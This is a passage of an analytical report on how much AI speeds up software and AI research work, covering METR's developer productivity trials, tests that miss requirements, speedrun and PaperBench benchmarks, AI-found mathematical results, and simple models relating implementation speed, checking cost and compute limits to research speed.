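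Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and did the work by hand.

The specifications for these tasks were largely settled, but much of the detail was unwritten. Some tasks came with only a short description, though the developers usually knew what a good solution would look like. They reported that the AI lacked information they had never written down. One explained that the model could not infer that a certain line had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility. Anthropic's Messages API had similar hidden requirements, but for these tasks at least one person knew them.

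The trial also left out much of the less settled work on these projects. Developers said the tasks were typical but on the small side for their work, and the trial did not cover design discussions or reviewing other people's code.

### Requirements that the tests leave out

METR has since tried to measure how much of an ordinary programming task its automated tests miss. For its *Research Update*, METR gave 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects to an unassisted agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent could not see the original developers' tests, and its code passed them in 38% of runs. This is close to what the model's time horizon would predict. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average, and the model succeeds about half the time on one-hour tasks in METR's usual collection.

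The staff then read 15 of the agent's patches, or proposed changes, and found none that a project could accept as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests for the new code, three had poor documentation, three broke rules on formatting or data types, and one did not do its main job correctly. Because the sample is small, up to about 18% of such patches could be acceptable. The reviewers were also METR staff who did not maintain the projects.

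METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had needed for the average task. The average estimate across all 15 patches was 42 minutes. If that were right, a developer who started from the agent's patch would save almost half of the 1.3 hours, but developers in the trial lost time. Some of the gap probably comes from the time those developers spent prompting, waiting, and reading code they then rejected. METR also describes its repair estimates as very rough.

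In a larger study from March 2026, METR asked four actual maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI patches without knowing who or what had written each one. The patches came from five models and addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that takes its problems from real bug reports and scores patches with automated tests. After adjusting for how strict the maintainers were, METR found that they would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

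The adjustment is necessary because the reviewers approved only 68% of the human-written patches in the sample, all of which their projects had accepted years before. The requirements for a patch therefore depend partly on the reviewer, and they are hard to call settled when reviewers for the same project might judge them differently at another time.

Many rejections were about style and the project's conventions, but some patches broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. Unlike human contributors, the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects better instructions to remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so models of late 2026 may do considerably better. But the studies show that a patch to a mature project can pass the tests and still need a good deal of work.

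### The developers and tasks that went missing

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated its trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code that carry out whole tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The repeat trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

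Neither interval excludes zero, but METR has a more serious reason to distrust the results. By late 2025 many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made such choices more common.

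Randomisation cannot correct for this, because the coin flip applies only to tasks that developers submit. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks in the trial, and that the tasks a developer holds back would take up a fifth of their working hours without AI. If AI saves 90% on those, as in the example of two hours instead of 20, the saving over all the developer's work is

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 90% ≈ 21%.

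A fairly small amount of missing work can therefore hide most of the gain. The figures in this example are invented, because nobody recorded what work developers held back, but they show why METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the remaining tasks make work without AI look faster than it was. Measuring time also became harder, because developers often work on something else while an agent runs. Some developers took on different kinds of tasks because they had an agent, so even an accurate estimate of the hours saved might not show how much more valuable their work had become.

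### A research task with a stopwatch

When researchers assign the task, developers can't withhold it. METR listed this among its possible remedies in February 2026, and by November it had run a pilot. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had the same task, which was to speed up a fine-tuning script. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Participants had eight hours of active working time and were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models: Opus 4.6, which wrote Carlini's C compiler, or the newer Fable 5.

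In a trial that compares two models, every participant has an AI, so nobody has to agree to work without one. This design also avoids the problem that people may lose the habit of working unaided. *Cyborg evals*, a proposal for trials of this kind, gives the example of a task that took people 8 hours unaided in 2024 and now takes them 20. An AI that had not improved would then seem 2.5 times as helpful as before. However, the design measures only the uplift of one model over another, so it does not show how either compares with no AI.

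METR found that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 (8 / 4.4). Comparing times is sensible because gains in performance are hard to interpret. It is not obvious, for example, how much better a script is if it runs in six minutes instead of seven. But this method makes the speed-up depend on how quickly people stop improving. If the Opus users had reached the same final performance after five hours and then made no more progress, a comparison at that point would give a speed-up of only 1.1.

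Flat progress also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose people with Fable 5 were reducing the running time by 2% an hour around the point where they matched the Opus users. An error of 2% in the Opus users' final result would then move the matching point by an hour in either direction, and the speed-up could be anything from 1.5 to 2.4. Any interval for this kind of study therefore depends on the shape of the progress curves as well as the number of participants. METR presents the work as a pilot of a method, so the figure of 1.8 is best treated as preliminary.

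The clock also counted only active human time. A model that can work alone for longer between instructions may do well on this measure without finishing any sooner in calendar time. Counting time this way is reasonable if researchers are limited by their own attention, but less so if they are mostly waiting for computers.

This task belongs in the row with a numerical score on the first section's ladder of tasks. As in a rebuild, participants start with a working program and know what it is for, but they have no existing version of the faster program they are meant to write. They have to guess which changes will help and try them, and some do nothing. This is discovery in a modest sense, although many of the useful changes are probably well-known techniques that only need adapting to the script.

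Open research also lacks a preset measure of success. Researchers have to decide whether to improve running time or work on a question that matters more, and a disappointing result may mean a bad idea, a bug or too small an experiment. Participants in METR's pilot were given the goal of reducing running time, and they could usually tell whether a change had worked by measuring it.

### The order of the trials and the size of the uplift

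The table orders the trials from the most to the least fully specified task and gives 95% intervals for four of the results.

| Trial | Task | Result with AI | Speed multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | Small web server with visible tests | 56% less time (21% to 89% less) | 2.3 |
| Google | One task set by the researchers | 21% less time | 1.3 |
| Cui and colleagues | Employees' normal work | 26% more pull requests | 1.3 |
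| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Developers' own projects | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) | 0.84 |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | Developers' own projects | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) | 1.2 |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | Developers' own projects | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) | 1.04 |
| METR, November 2026 | Speeding up a fine-tuning script | 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6 | 1.8 over an older AI |

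Uplift decreases from the top of the table to METR's first trial, as it would if it depended on how settled the task was. Changes in the tools can't explain the decrease, because AI improved a great deal between 2022 and 2025, which should have raised uplift. But the freelancers were writing a small program from scratch, while METR's developers were changing huge programs they knew extremely well. Either difference could explain the lower uplift.

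The last row does not fit the pattern. If Opus 4.6 did not slow people down on the fine-tuning script, then Fable 5 made them at least 1.8 times as fast as unaided people. That is a larger gain than in any of the trials on ordinary work, even though less of the task was settled in advance. The models were also much newer, so the row doesn't refute the claim, but it does show that forecasters cannot treat the low figures from 2025 as a limit on what AI can do for less settled work.

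Comparisons within a single trial are more informative, because the tools, the dates and most of the people stay the same. For many of the tasks in METR's first trial, developers rated in advance how much experience they had with that type of work. AI slowed them down more on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones, and more when they did not need to look anything up. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence and warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

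AI did better on unfamiliar tasks, which are the less settled ones from the point of view of the person doing them. One developer, who had never used a feature called Git hooks, thought that the job would have taken three more hours without AI. The answer was new to the developer, but other people had published it long before. On familiar tasks, developers already knew the answer and often had information about the project that the AI lacked.

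*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses METR's second trial and estimates a time saving of 6% over all the tasks. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%. TFD also adjusted roughly for missing tasks and developers, deliberately choosing assumptions that favoured a high figure, and estimated a saving of 20%.

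The split by task suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps, but it is weak evidence. TFD gives no intervals, and its one-hour cut-off was chosen partly because it made the difference larger. Developers can predict a saving of an hour only on a task that would take more than an hour, so the split partly separates long tasks from short ones. It does not separate settled tasks from unsettled ones, since long jobs could fall on the same side whether they had a complete specification or almost none.

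The comparison between groups of developers also doesn't support the simplest explanation of the 2025 slowdown. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, where AI should miss less hidden context. They were therefore expected to save more time, but their estimated saving was 4%, against 18% for the returning developers. The intervals overlap so much that the new recruits' true saving could easily be the larger one, but the estimates show no sign of this.

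A better reading of the trials is that uplift depends on both whether anyone has settled how to do the task and whether the AI has access to that knowledge. The web server task was largely settled, and the AI had good access to what was known. The developers' own projects were also largely settled, but the AI had less access to that knowledge, and it did worst there. Research with no settled answer is a separate case, and only the pilot comes close to it. On this reading, the low uplift in METR's first trial is evidence about unwritten knowledge but provides little evidence about discovery.

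A direct test of the original claim would randomly assign both how fully each task is specified and whether developers can use AI. The same developers would do comparable tasks, some with a full set of tests and a reference program and others with only a short statement of the goal. If the tasks were split equally between the two kinds of specification, the interval for the difference in AI's effect would be about twice as wide as the interval for its overall effect. Matching the precision of METR's second trial would therefore take about four times as many tasks, or more than 3,000. By the same arithmetic, the gap of 7 percentage points in TFD's reanalysis probably has a margin of error of around 20 points.

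## Whether AI can find what no one has specified

The case for discounting reimplementations assumes that discovery is harder to automate than reimplementation. The uplift trials could not test this because none of them varied how much of a task was specified in advance while keeping the rest the same. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) did so for AI agents working without people.

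### Known improvements, with and without hints

The benchmark's tasks come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on eight chips. Between mid-2024 and May 2025, contributors set 21 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. In each of the 19 tasks, an agent gets the program behind one record and has to write a faster one. It works either from the program alone or with a hint about how people set the next record, written as pseudocode (an outline of the code), a prose description or a miniature research paper.

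The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovers,

(*t*_old − *t*_agent) / (*t*_old − *t*_next),

where the three times are those of the starting program, the agent's program and the next human record. If people went from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reaches 9, it scores 0.5.

Without hints, no agent averaged more than 0.2. OpenAI's o3-mini, generally the best of the four models, scored about 0.4 with pseudocode and 0.46 in its best set of trials with all three hints. These hints therefore at least doubled its score, which seems to support the assumption. But with only the prose description, o3-mini scored between 0.16 and 0.26, depending on how it searched for solutions, so knowing the idea helped little without pseudocode. DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it introduced bugs when implementing complicated changes.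 These models were still poor at reimplementation, so the experiment could not show how much harder discovery would be for a model that was good at reimplementation.

The runs without hints were also an imperfect test of discovery, because some of the records may have been in the models' training data.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested reproduction alone, on a larger scale. Agents had to write the code and run the experiments for 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference without looking at the original code. The best agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21% of the available credit. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs earned 41% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 earned 27%.

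Even with the full papers and clarifications from their authors, the PhDs earned less than half the credit in two days, which shows how much a published result can leave unsettled. More time would have helped, since Starace and colleagues expected each paper to take an expert at least several days. Grading one attempt took an expert tens of hours, so the researchers built an AI judge to do it.

The scores in both studies are out of date, since the models tested are about two years old. METR tests new models on a constrained version of the speedrun. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because it did so well on this version of the speedrun.

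### What agents have found in model training

In the live speedrun, nobody can tell an agent what the next improvement is. By early 2026, contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.4 minutes, and people had credited AI systems with helping on four recent improvements. Two of these used standard techniques. One replaced slow loops with calls to a faster library, saving about 1.2%, and the other merged two operations so that the chip no longer had to write an intermediate result to memory, saving 0.9%. By contrast, in October 2024 human contributors cut the time by 21% with Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's weights during training, which developers have since used on much larger models.

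This comparison is unfair to the AI systems, because the early records were set when there was far more waste to remove. The records that took the time from 45 minutes to 3 cut it by an average of about 13% each. The next 56 took it from about 3 minutes to 1.4, a little over 1% each. The AI contributions were therefore roughly typical in size for their time. People were still producing deeper ideas, such as a new variant of the model's attention mechanism in January 2026, but most of their recent records must have been small too.

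Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, leaves the whole search to an agent. The agent edits the training program for a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes on one chip, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. In about two days, an agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together. These changes shortened the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%, or an average of 0.6% per change.

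Most of the successful changes Karpathy described were adjustments to settings, such as the constants that control how fast the model learns or an extra multiplier in the attention mechanism. Some changed only the random seed, the number that determines the model's random starting values, so any gain from them was luck. Karpathy did not consider the results groundbreaking research, but he thought the improvements were real, and he had missed them when tuning the program by hand. Nobody had specified them, so they count as discoveries, though modest ones. The 680 or so failures count too, since somebody had to learn that those changes didn't help.

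### Months of software, days of research

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has tried the same AI system on both kinds of work. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), he describes two software projects that he thought would each take 3 to 30 person-years. After one or two hours of written guidance from him, the agents made what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful progress. One project came close to a large commercial program in some respects, though it had bugs and missing features. The other was mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind.

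Greenblatt also gave the system an AI research task, improving something that people had already optimised well. He estimated its progress at between a few days and a little over a week of a strong professional's work. If a month has 21 working days, the agents did roughly 10 to 80 times as much work on the software as on the research. Greenblatt does not identify the tasks, and the estimates are one person's judgement, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if they were far off.

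He attributes the success on software to an agent's ability to write its own tests and work against them until its budget runs out. The agent makes plenty of bad decisions, but the tests expose them and it tries again. Easy checking also helps with training, because AI companies can train models on tasks that a computer can mark, as DeepSeek did with R1.

But Greenblatt described the research task as easy to check too, so difficulty of checking can't explain why the agents did so much less on it. He attributes the difference to the agents being poor at finding good ideas, deciding which to investigate and dividing their time among them. They spent most of the run making small tweaks. They also wasted time waiting for experiments to finish, which he thought better instructions would partly fix. Greenblatt ran these trials with models from around the beginning of 2026, and the gap may have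 changed since.

### Tasks that depend on judgement

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), METR's capability update of November 2026, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's collection. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models can now finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times are estimates, as they were for MirrorCode.

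Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true only if the bar was lower than actual usefulness, but the ratings still show noticeable improvement in a year.

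Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This task requires judging arguments that someone else has written, when no program can check the answer. This is evidence that judgement is hard for current models even when they don't need to come up with new ideas.

METR had seen the same weakness in June, when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5. The evaluation included 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had completed before. On a separate open-ended research task, however, it focused on the wrong measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

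Records from inside AI companies suggest that much everyday work resembles the open-ended tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation from METR's benchmark. Faisal reports that the internal figures were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times as long, or about nine hours and six hours. Most of what employees ask of an AI probably doesn't require a discovery, so missing context and the lack of an automatic check are likelier reasons for the gap, as they were for the experienced developers in METR's first trial.

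### Three open problems in mathematics

In 2026 AI solved several problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. If novelty were the main obstacle, AI should do worst on problems like these.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. For a suitably scaled square grid, the number grows slightly faster than *n*, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month. Although Erdős posed the question and people at OpenAI decided which of the model's results to announce, the model produced the disproof.

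The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if a map built from polynomials scales volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere (its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant), another polynomial map reverses it. By July 2026 someone working with Anthropic's Fable had found a counterexample in three dimensions, which extends to any higher dimension by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged. To check it, one confirms that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that two different inputs give the same output, which makes reversal impossible. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that this check is extremely quick but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find the example. People again supplied the question, and this time they also knew what a counterexample would have to look like.

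The third case is the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of the problem lists four theorems, any one of which would settle it, and two of them allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. On September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof of breakdown with such a force. According to Live Science's article *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours.

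Whether people also supplied the method is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started with a promising approach, and finding one can be a large part of a discovery, but they still had to complete a proof that nobody had published. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the equations break down even without an outside force. They relied heavily on AI, and dividing the credit between them and their models would be as hard as separating specification from implementation in a software project.

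Gebru and Bender argue in *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an opinion article about the AI announcements of summer 2026, that AI's mathematical breakthroughs proved less novel than they looked once experts examined them. This may well be true of some of the techniques, since most human proofs also combine known techniques. It is less convincing about the answers, because the literature contained no counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture to copy.

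In all three cases, though, people had stated the problem precisely enough for anyone to recognise a solution. None of the models had to identify unit distances as worth studying. Mathematicians had spent decades working out which questions were deep, and the AI systems started from that work, much as someone reimplementing a program starts from its requirements.

### Novelty against ease of checking

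The table sorts the main examples by whether people had already settled the answer and whether checking an answer takes far less effort than the work itself.

| | Cheap to check | Costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Rebuilding gotree: near-perfect. Greenblatt's software projects: 3 to 12 months of progress. | Anthropic's Messages API: a first version in a week, then months of comparison. Patches to mature projects: maintainers would reject half of those that pass the tests. PaperBench: 21% in 2025. |
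| Unsettled | The three mathematical problems: solved. Autoresearch: an 11% gain from small changes. Greenblatt's research task: days to just over a week of progress. | Designing evaluations for METR: none useful. Choosing measures and priorities in open-ended research: poor in June 2026. |

The placement is approximate. Nine mathematicians had to read the unit distance proof to check it, whereas a computer can check the Navier–Stokes proof. Greenblatt's software projects also left more unspecified than a strict rebuild would.

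AI did much better on the mathematics than on some of the settled work in the top right, which is hard to explain if novelty is the main obstacle. Dates account for part of the difference, since the patches came from models no newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the PaperBench agents were older still. But the bottom row has examples from the same few months of 2026, when AI systems found new mathematics and failed to design an evaluation METR could use. Both tasks required something new, but only the mathematics came with a reliable check.

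Trends over time also support this view. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, and those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers. It found no acceleration on the fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, but had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI notes that companies have deliberately trained models on programming and mathematics. The pattern could therefore change if companies found a good way to train judgement. METR's higher rating for Opus 5.5 may be an early sign that they can.

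The best evidence that novelty matters comes from comparisons within the left-hand column. Greenblatt's software and research tasks were both easy to check, but the agents did far more on the software. Zhao and colleagues measured every speedrun task the same way, and o3-mini did much better when the pseudocode gave it the answer. Mathematics offers a similar argument. Early in 2026, Tao said that people had solved fifty-odd of Erdős's problems with AI assistance, but about six hundred remained. A proof of any of them could in principle be checked, so ease of checking was clearly not enough.

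The two explanations are easier to reconcile if we think of research as a series of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *q* and takes time *c* to make and check. The average time per success is *c*/*q*. Novelty lowers *q*, because nobody knows which attempts will work, while difficulty of checking raises *c*. In autoresearch, about 20 of 700 attempts succeeded, so *q* was about 0.03 and a success took 35 attempts on average. At five minutes each, that is about three hours on one chip. If every attempt needed a day of training on a large cluster, one small improvement would take more than a month of the cluster's time at the same success rate.

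Research taste, the ability to tell in advance which ideas are promising, raises *q*, and it saves the most when each experiment is expensive. An agent with little taste can make up for it by trying hundreds of ideas on a small model, but a company could not afford hundreds of full-sized training runs. Some findings from small models carry over to large ones, as Muon did, but others don't, so small experiments may not reliably show whether an idea works at full size.

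Unreliable checks do more damage when the work is novel, so a test suite that is adequate for a translation can be nearly useless for a search. Suppose a check passes every good result and 5% of the bad ones. If half of an agent's attempts are good, as they might be in a rebuild, about 95% of the results that pass are good. If only 3% of the attempts are good, as in autoresearch, about 38% of the results that pass are good, and most of the apparent discoveries are false.

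At least on the evidence of 2026, then, ease of checking predicts whether AI can do a task at all better than novelty does, though novelty has a large effect on the resources the task takes. For AI research, the premise that needs testing is therefore how much of the work lets an agent check its attempts easily and reliably, which matters more than how much people have already settled. The work that can be checked this way includes some real discovery.

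### The easiest problems first

The successes may also reflect which problems AI has reached so far. Tao has described AI as good at working systematically through a long list of problems and solving the easiest. The economist Tom Cunningham compares this to picking apples, where each new model quickly takes the fruit within its reach and progress then stalls until a better model arrives. On his loose reading of the evidence in March 2026, agents could make about as much progress on an optimisation problem as a professional could in a month, but further effort by the agents then added little.

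On this view, the starting point affects the result as much as the agent does. An agent may find 20 improvements in a program that only people have tuned, because people get bored before they find all the small gains. A second agent of the same kind, starting from the improved program, would find fewer. Consistent with this, Greenblatt's agents struggled with something that was already well optimised. This also implies that two agents on one problem may achieve much less than two people would, so a company could not turn a good result from one agent into a research programme by running a thousand copies.

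The Navier–Stokes proof is hard to reconcile with this pattern. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of one agent working continuously. If returns always fell off after the equivalent of a month of professional effort, most of that work should have been wasted. Perhaps much of it was, since we can't tell from the total how many agents contributed. But the problem had been open for generations, and nobody would have ranked it or the Jacobian conjecture among the easiest in mathematics.

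A defender of the view can reply that these problems were easy for AI, even if people thought they were hard. That might be right, since a counterexample that requires an odd combination of algebra could be easier to find for a model that can try many combinations than for a person. But unless somebody can say in advance which problems are easy for AI, defenders can explain any success this way after the fact without predicting any. A better test would be to fix a list of open problems and record when AI solves each one. If the view is right, solutions should come in bursts after each new model and be rare in between, even when companies spend more on the old one.

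Those bursts would be hard to see if releases came quickly, and human discoveries also keep creating new easy improvements to find. Muon, for instance, gave contributors to the speedrun a new set of constants to tune. An agent that can only tune would still speed up research, but its contribution would depend on how often someone came up with something like Muon.

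## From coding speed to research speed in forecasts

An AI that only codes or tunes can speed up research only to the extent that this work took up researchers' time. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 40 of them on implementation. An AI that implements 30 times as fast, roughly the like-for-like ratio for Bun, cuts those 40 hours to one hour and 20 minutes. The other 60 hours don't change, so the project takes a little over 61 hours and research goes about 1.6 times as fast. If implementation had taken 80 of the 100 hours, the project would take under 23 hours and research would go 4.4 times as fast.

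Both results come from the first section's formula for settled work, with implementation as the part that gets faster. If implementation takes a share *p* of the time and AI does it *k* times as fast, research speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

Even an infinitely fast AI would raise the two results only to about 1.7 and 5, because the work AI doesn't speed up soon takes nearly all the remaining time.

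| AI's speed on implementation | Research speed-up, *p* = 0.4 | Research speed-up, *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 30 times | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Unlimited | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 30 times, plus checking that takes a third of the old implementation time | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The row for 6 times gives the result if inherited decisions inflated a ratio of 30 fivefold, about the largest inflation consistent with the records of software effort. At *p* = 0.4, the result falls only from 1.6 to 1.5. Doubling *p* changes it far more. A forecaster of research speed should therefore worry less about whether Bun's ratio is 8, 33 or 170 and more about *p*, which a rebuild provides no evidence about.

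Checking also matters more than AI speed. By METR's rough estimate, repairing an AI patch that passes its tests takes about a third as long as the original task. If checking and repair take a fraction *v* of the old implementation time, *p*/*k* in the formula becomes *p*(1/*k* + *v*). With *v* at one-third, implementation overall can be at most three times as fast, however fast the AI is. If *v* is close to one, people lose time by using AI, as the developers METR studied in early 2025 did. Better tests would lower *v*. Research code may have a higher *v* than ordinary software, because a bug in an experiment can look like a disappointing result.

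One way to estimate *p* is to ask researchers. In 2024, Epoch AI interviewed eight of them about automating their work. They disagreed about how fast it would go, but they expected engineering tasks such as coding and debugging to drive most of the automation over the next five years. Eight interviews are enough to rank kinds of work but too few to determine *p*, and they took place before agents could complete large projects alone. The researchers' ranking has held up fairly well. According to the *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute in November 2026, agents at AI companies write code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

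Another way is to work backwards from an estimate of uplift. The forecasting group AI Futures Project cites a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI makes AI research labour 1.7 times as productive. With *k* at 30, the formula gives 1.7 when *p* is about 0.43. But a larger *p* with a lot of checking would give the same figure, so this method can't separate the effect of *p* from the effect of checking.

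### When implementation becomes cheap

The main objection to this arithmetic is that the shares are not fixed. Researchers choose projects partly by how much work they take. An idea that needs a month of engineering may never be tested, but at 30 times the speed the engineering takes less than a day. Faster implementation then leads to discovery, because the researcher learns something they otherwise wouldn't have. The hundreds of small trials by Karpathy's agent are an example.

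With the faster AI, a researcher could complete 4.4 of the 100-hour projects with 80 hours of implementation in the time one used to take. They could also spend 20 hours on one idea, as before, and use the other 80 to build 30 variants of it. Sometimes the variants will be worth more than the extra projects. DeepSeek found that one training method looked much worse than its rival until somebody changed a single setting, and a team that could build only one version would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Researchers can still build one version of each idea, so the option to build more cannot lower the gain below 4.4 and may raise it.

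Greenblatt gives another reason to take the objection seriously. He thinks much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research that doesn't depend on brilliant ideas, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up a lot.

If an AI writes the code for 30 variants of an experiment, somebody still has to read the results. That is easy if each variant ends in one reliable number, as in Karpathy's experiment, and slow if the reader has to work out what went wrong in each. The variants also need 30 times the computing power of one. A company whose chips are already busy can't run them all, however quickly an AI writes the code. It could move chips from serving customers to research, but it has a limited number to move.

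### Labour, computing power and substitution

Computing power limits research less if labour can substitute for it, which it can to some extent. Researchers with spare time can catch bugs before an expensive run, get more out of old results, design smaller experiments, or make the training code more efficient, as the participants in METR's pilot did. Economists measure this substitutability with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, research needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, so extra labour is useless without extra chips. The higher σ is, the better one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

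Suppose labour has weight *a* in research, meaning that 1% more labour initially adds *a*% to research effort. If labour grows *k*-fold while computing power stays the same, research effort grows by a factor of

((1 − *a*) + *a*·*k*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

When σ is 1, this becomes *k*^*a*. When σ is one-half, ρ is −1 and the formula is the same as the one for research time, with *a* in place of *p*. The table uses one-half for *a* purely for illustration.

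| σ | 30 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1/2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 2/3 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 5.5 | No ceiling |

Any value of σ below 1 implies a ceiling on how much AI labor can speed up research, and that ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. Forecasters can therefore agree about how fast AI codes but disagree greatly about what a company with millions of AI workers would achieve. Reimplementation tasks can't settle the disagreement, because an agent translating a program needs to run tests but doesn't need to train models.

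Some evidence against the lowest values comes from Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that METR found faster progress at the company without faster growth in training compute, and that METR attributes most of the change to AI. If METR is right, extra labour can speed up progress even when training compute grows no faster. Davidson thinks the finding is compatible with the more moderate view that computing power will cap research at several times today's pace, and he still considers such bottlenecks very plausible.

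A related worry is that some methods help only at large scale, so work on small models would not reveal their value. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design might make small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and runs 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A company limited to the smaller scale would probably not pursue it. Because computing power was growing quickly while past algorithms were developed, their rate of improvement could overstate what researchers would find with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson concludes that the effect is small, but this depends on his guess about how AI companies measure algorithmic progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

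### Software that is cheap to check and needs no new ideas

Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt asks which pieces of AI research resemble the work that AI already does extremely well, rather than estimating a single *p*. He starts with software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, then narrows these to ones that don't need ideas beyond those already on the internet. Nearly all rebuilds fall in this narrower group, and he thinks AI is especially good at making replacements for existing programs.

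In March 2026, Greenblatt estimated that AI would succeed half the time on tasks in the narrower group that take a person between a month and several years. These were around 20 times as long as the METR tasks on which AI succeeded half the time, and he had expected them to be only about 4 times as long. He also thought that AI's time horizon was two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. If both guesses are right, a time horizon measured on rebuilds is 40 to 60 times too long for a company's everyday work. The OpenAI and Google records described in the previous section suggest an even larger discrepancy. Greenblatt expected the horizon on rebuild-like tasks to be far shorter at a 90% success rate.

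Greenblatt thinks easy checking helps more by letting an agent check its own work as it goes than by letting a company grade the task in training.

The table gives his judgement of how much AI research fits the narrower group.

| Work | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| Writing a fast version of an experiment or model design from an exact specification | Yes. The AI can compare it at small scale with a slow version known to be correct |
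| Building or optimising well-specified internal tools | Yes |
| Experiments on prompts, or on the software that runs a model as an agent | Yes, if a good and cheap benchmark exists |
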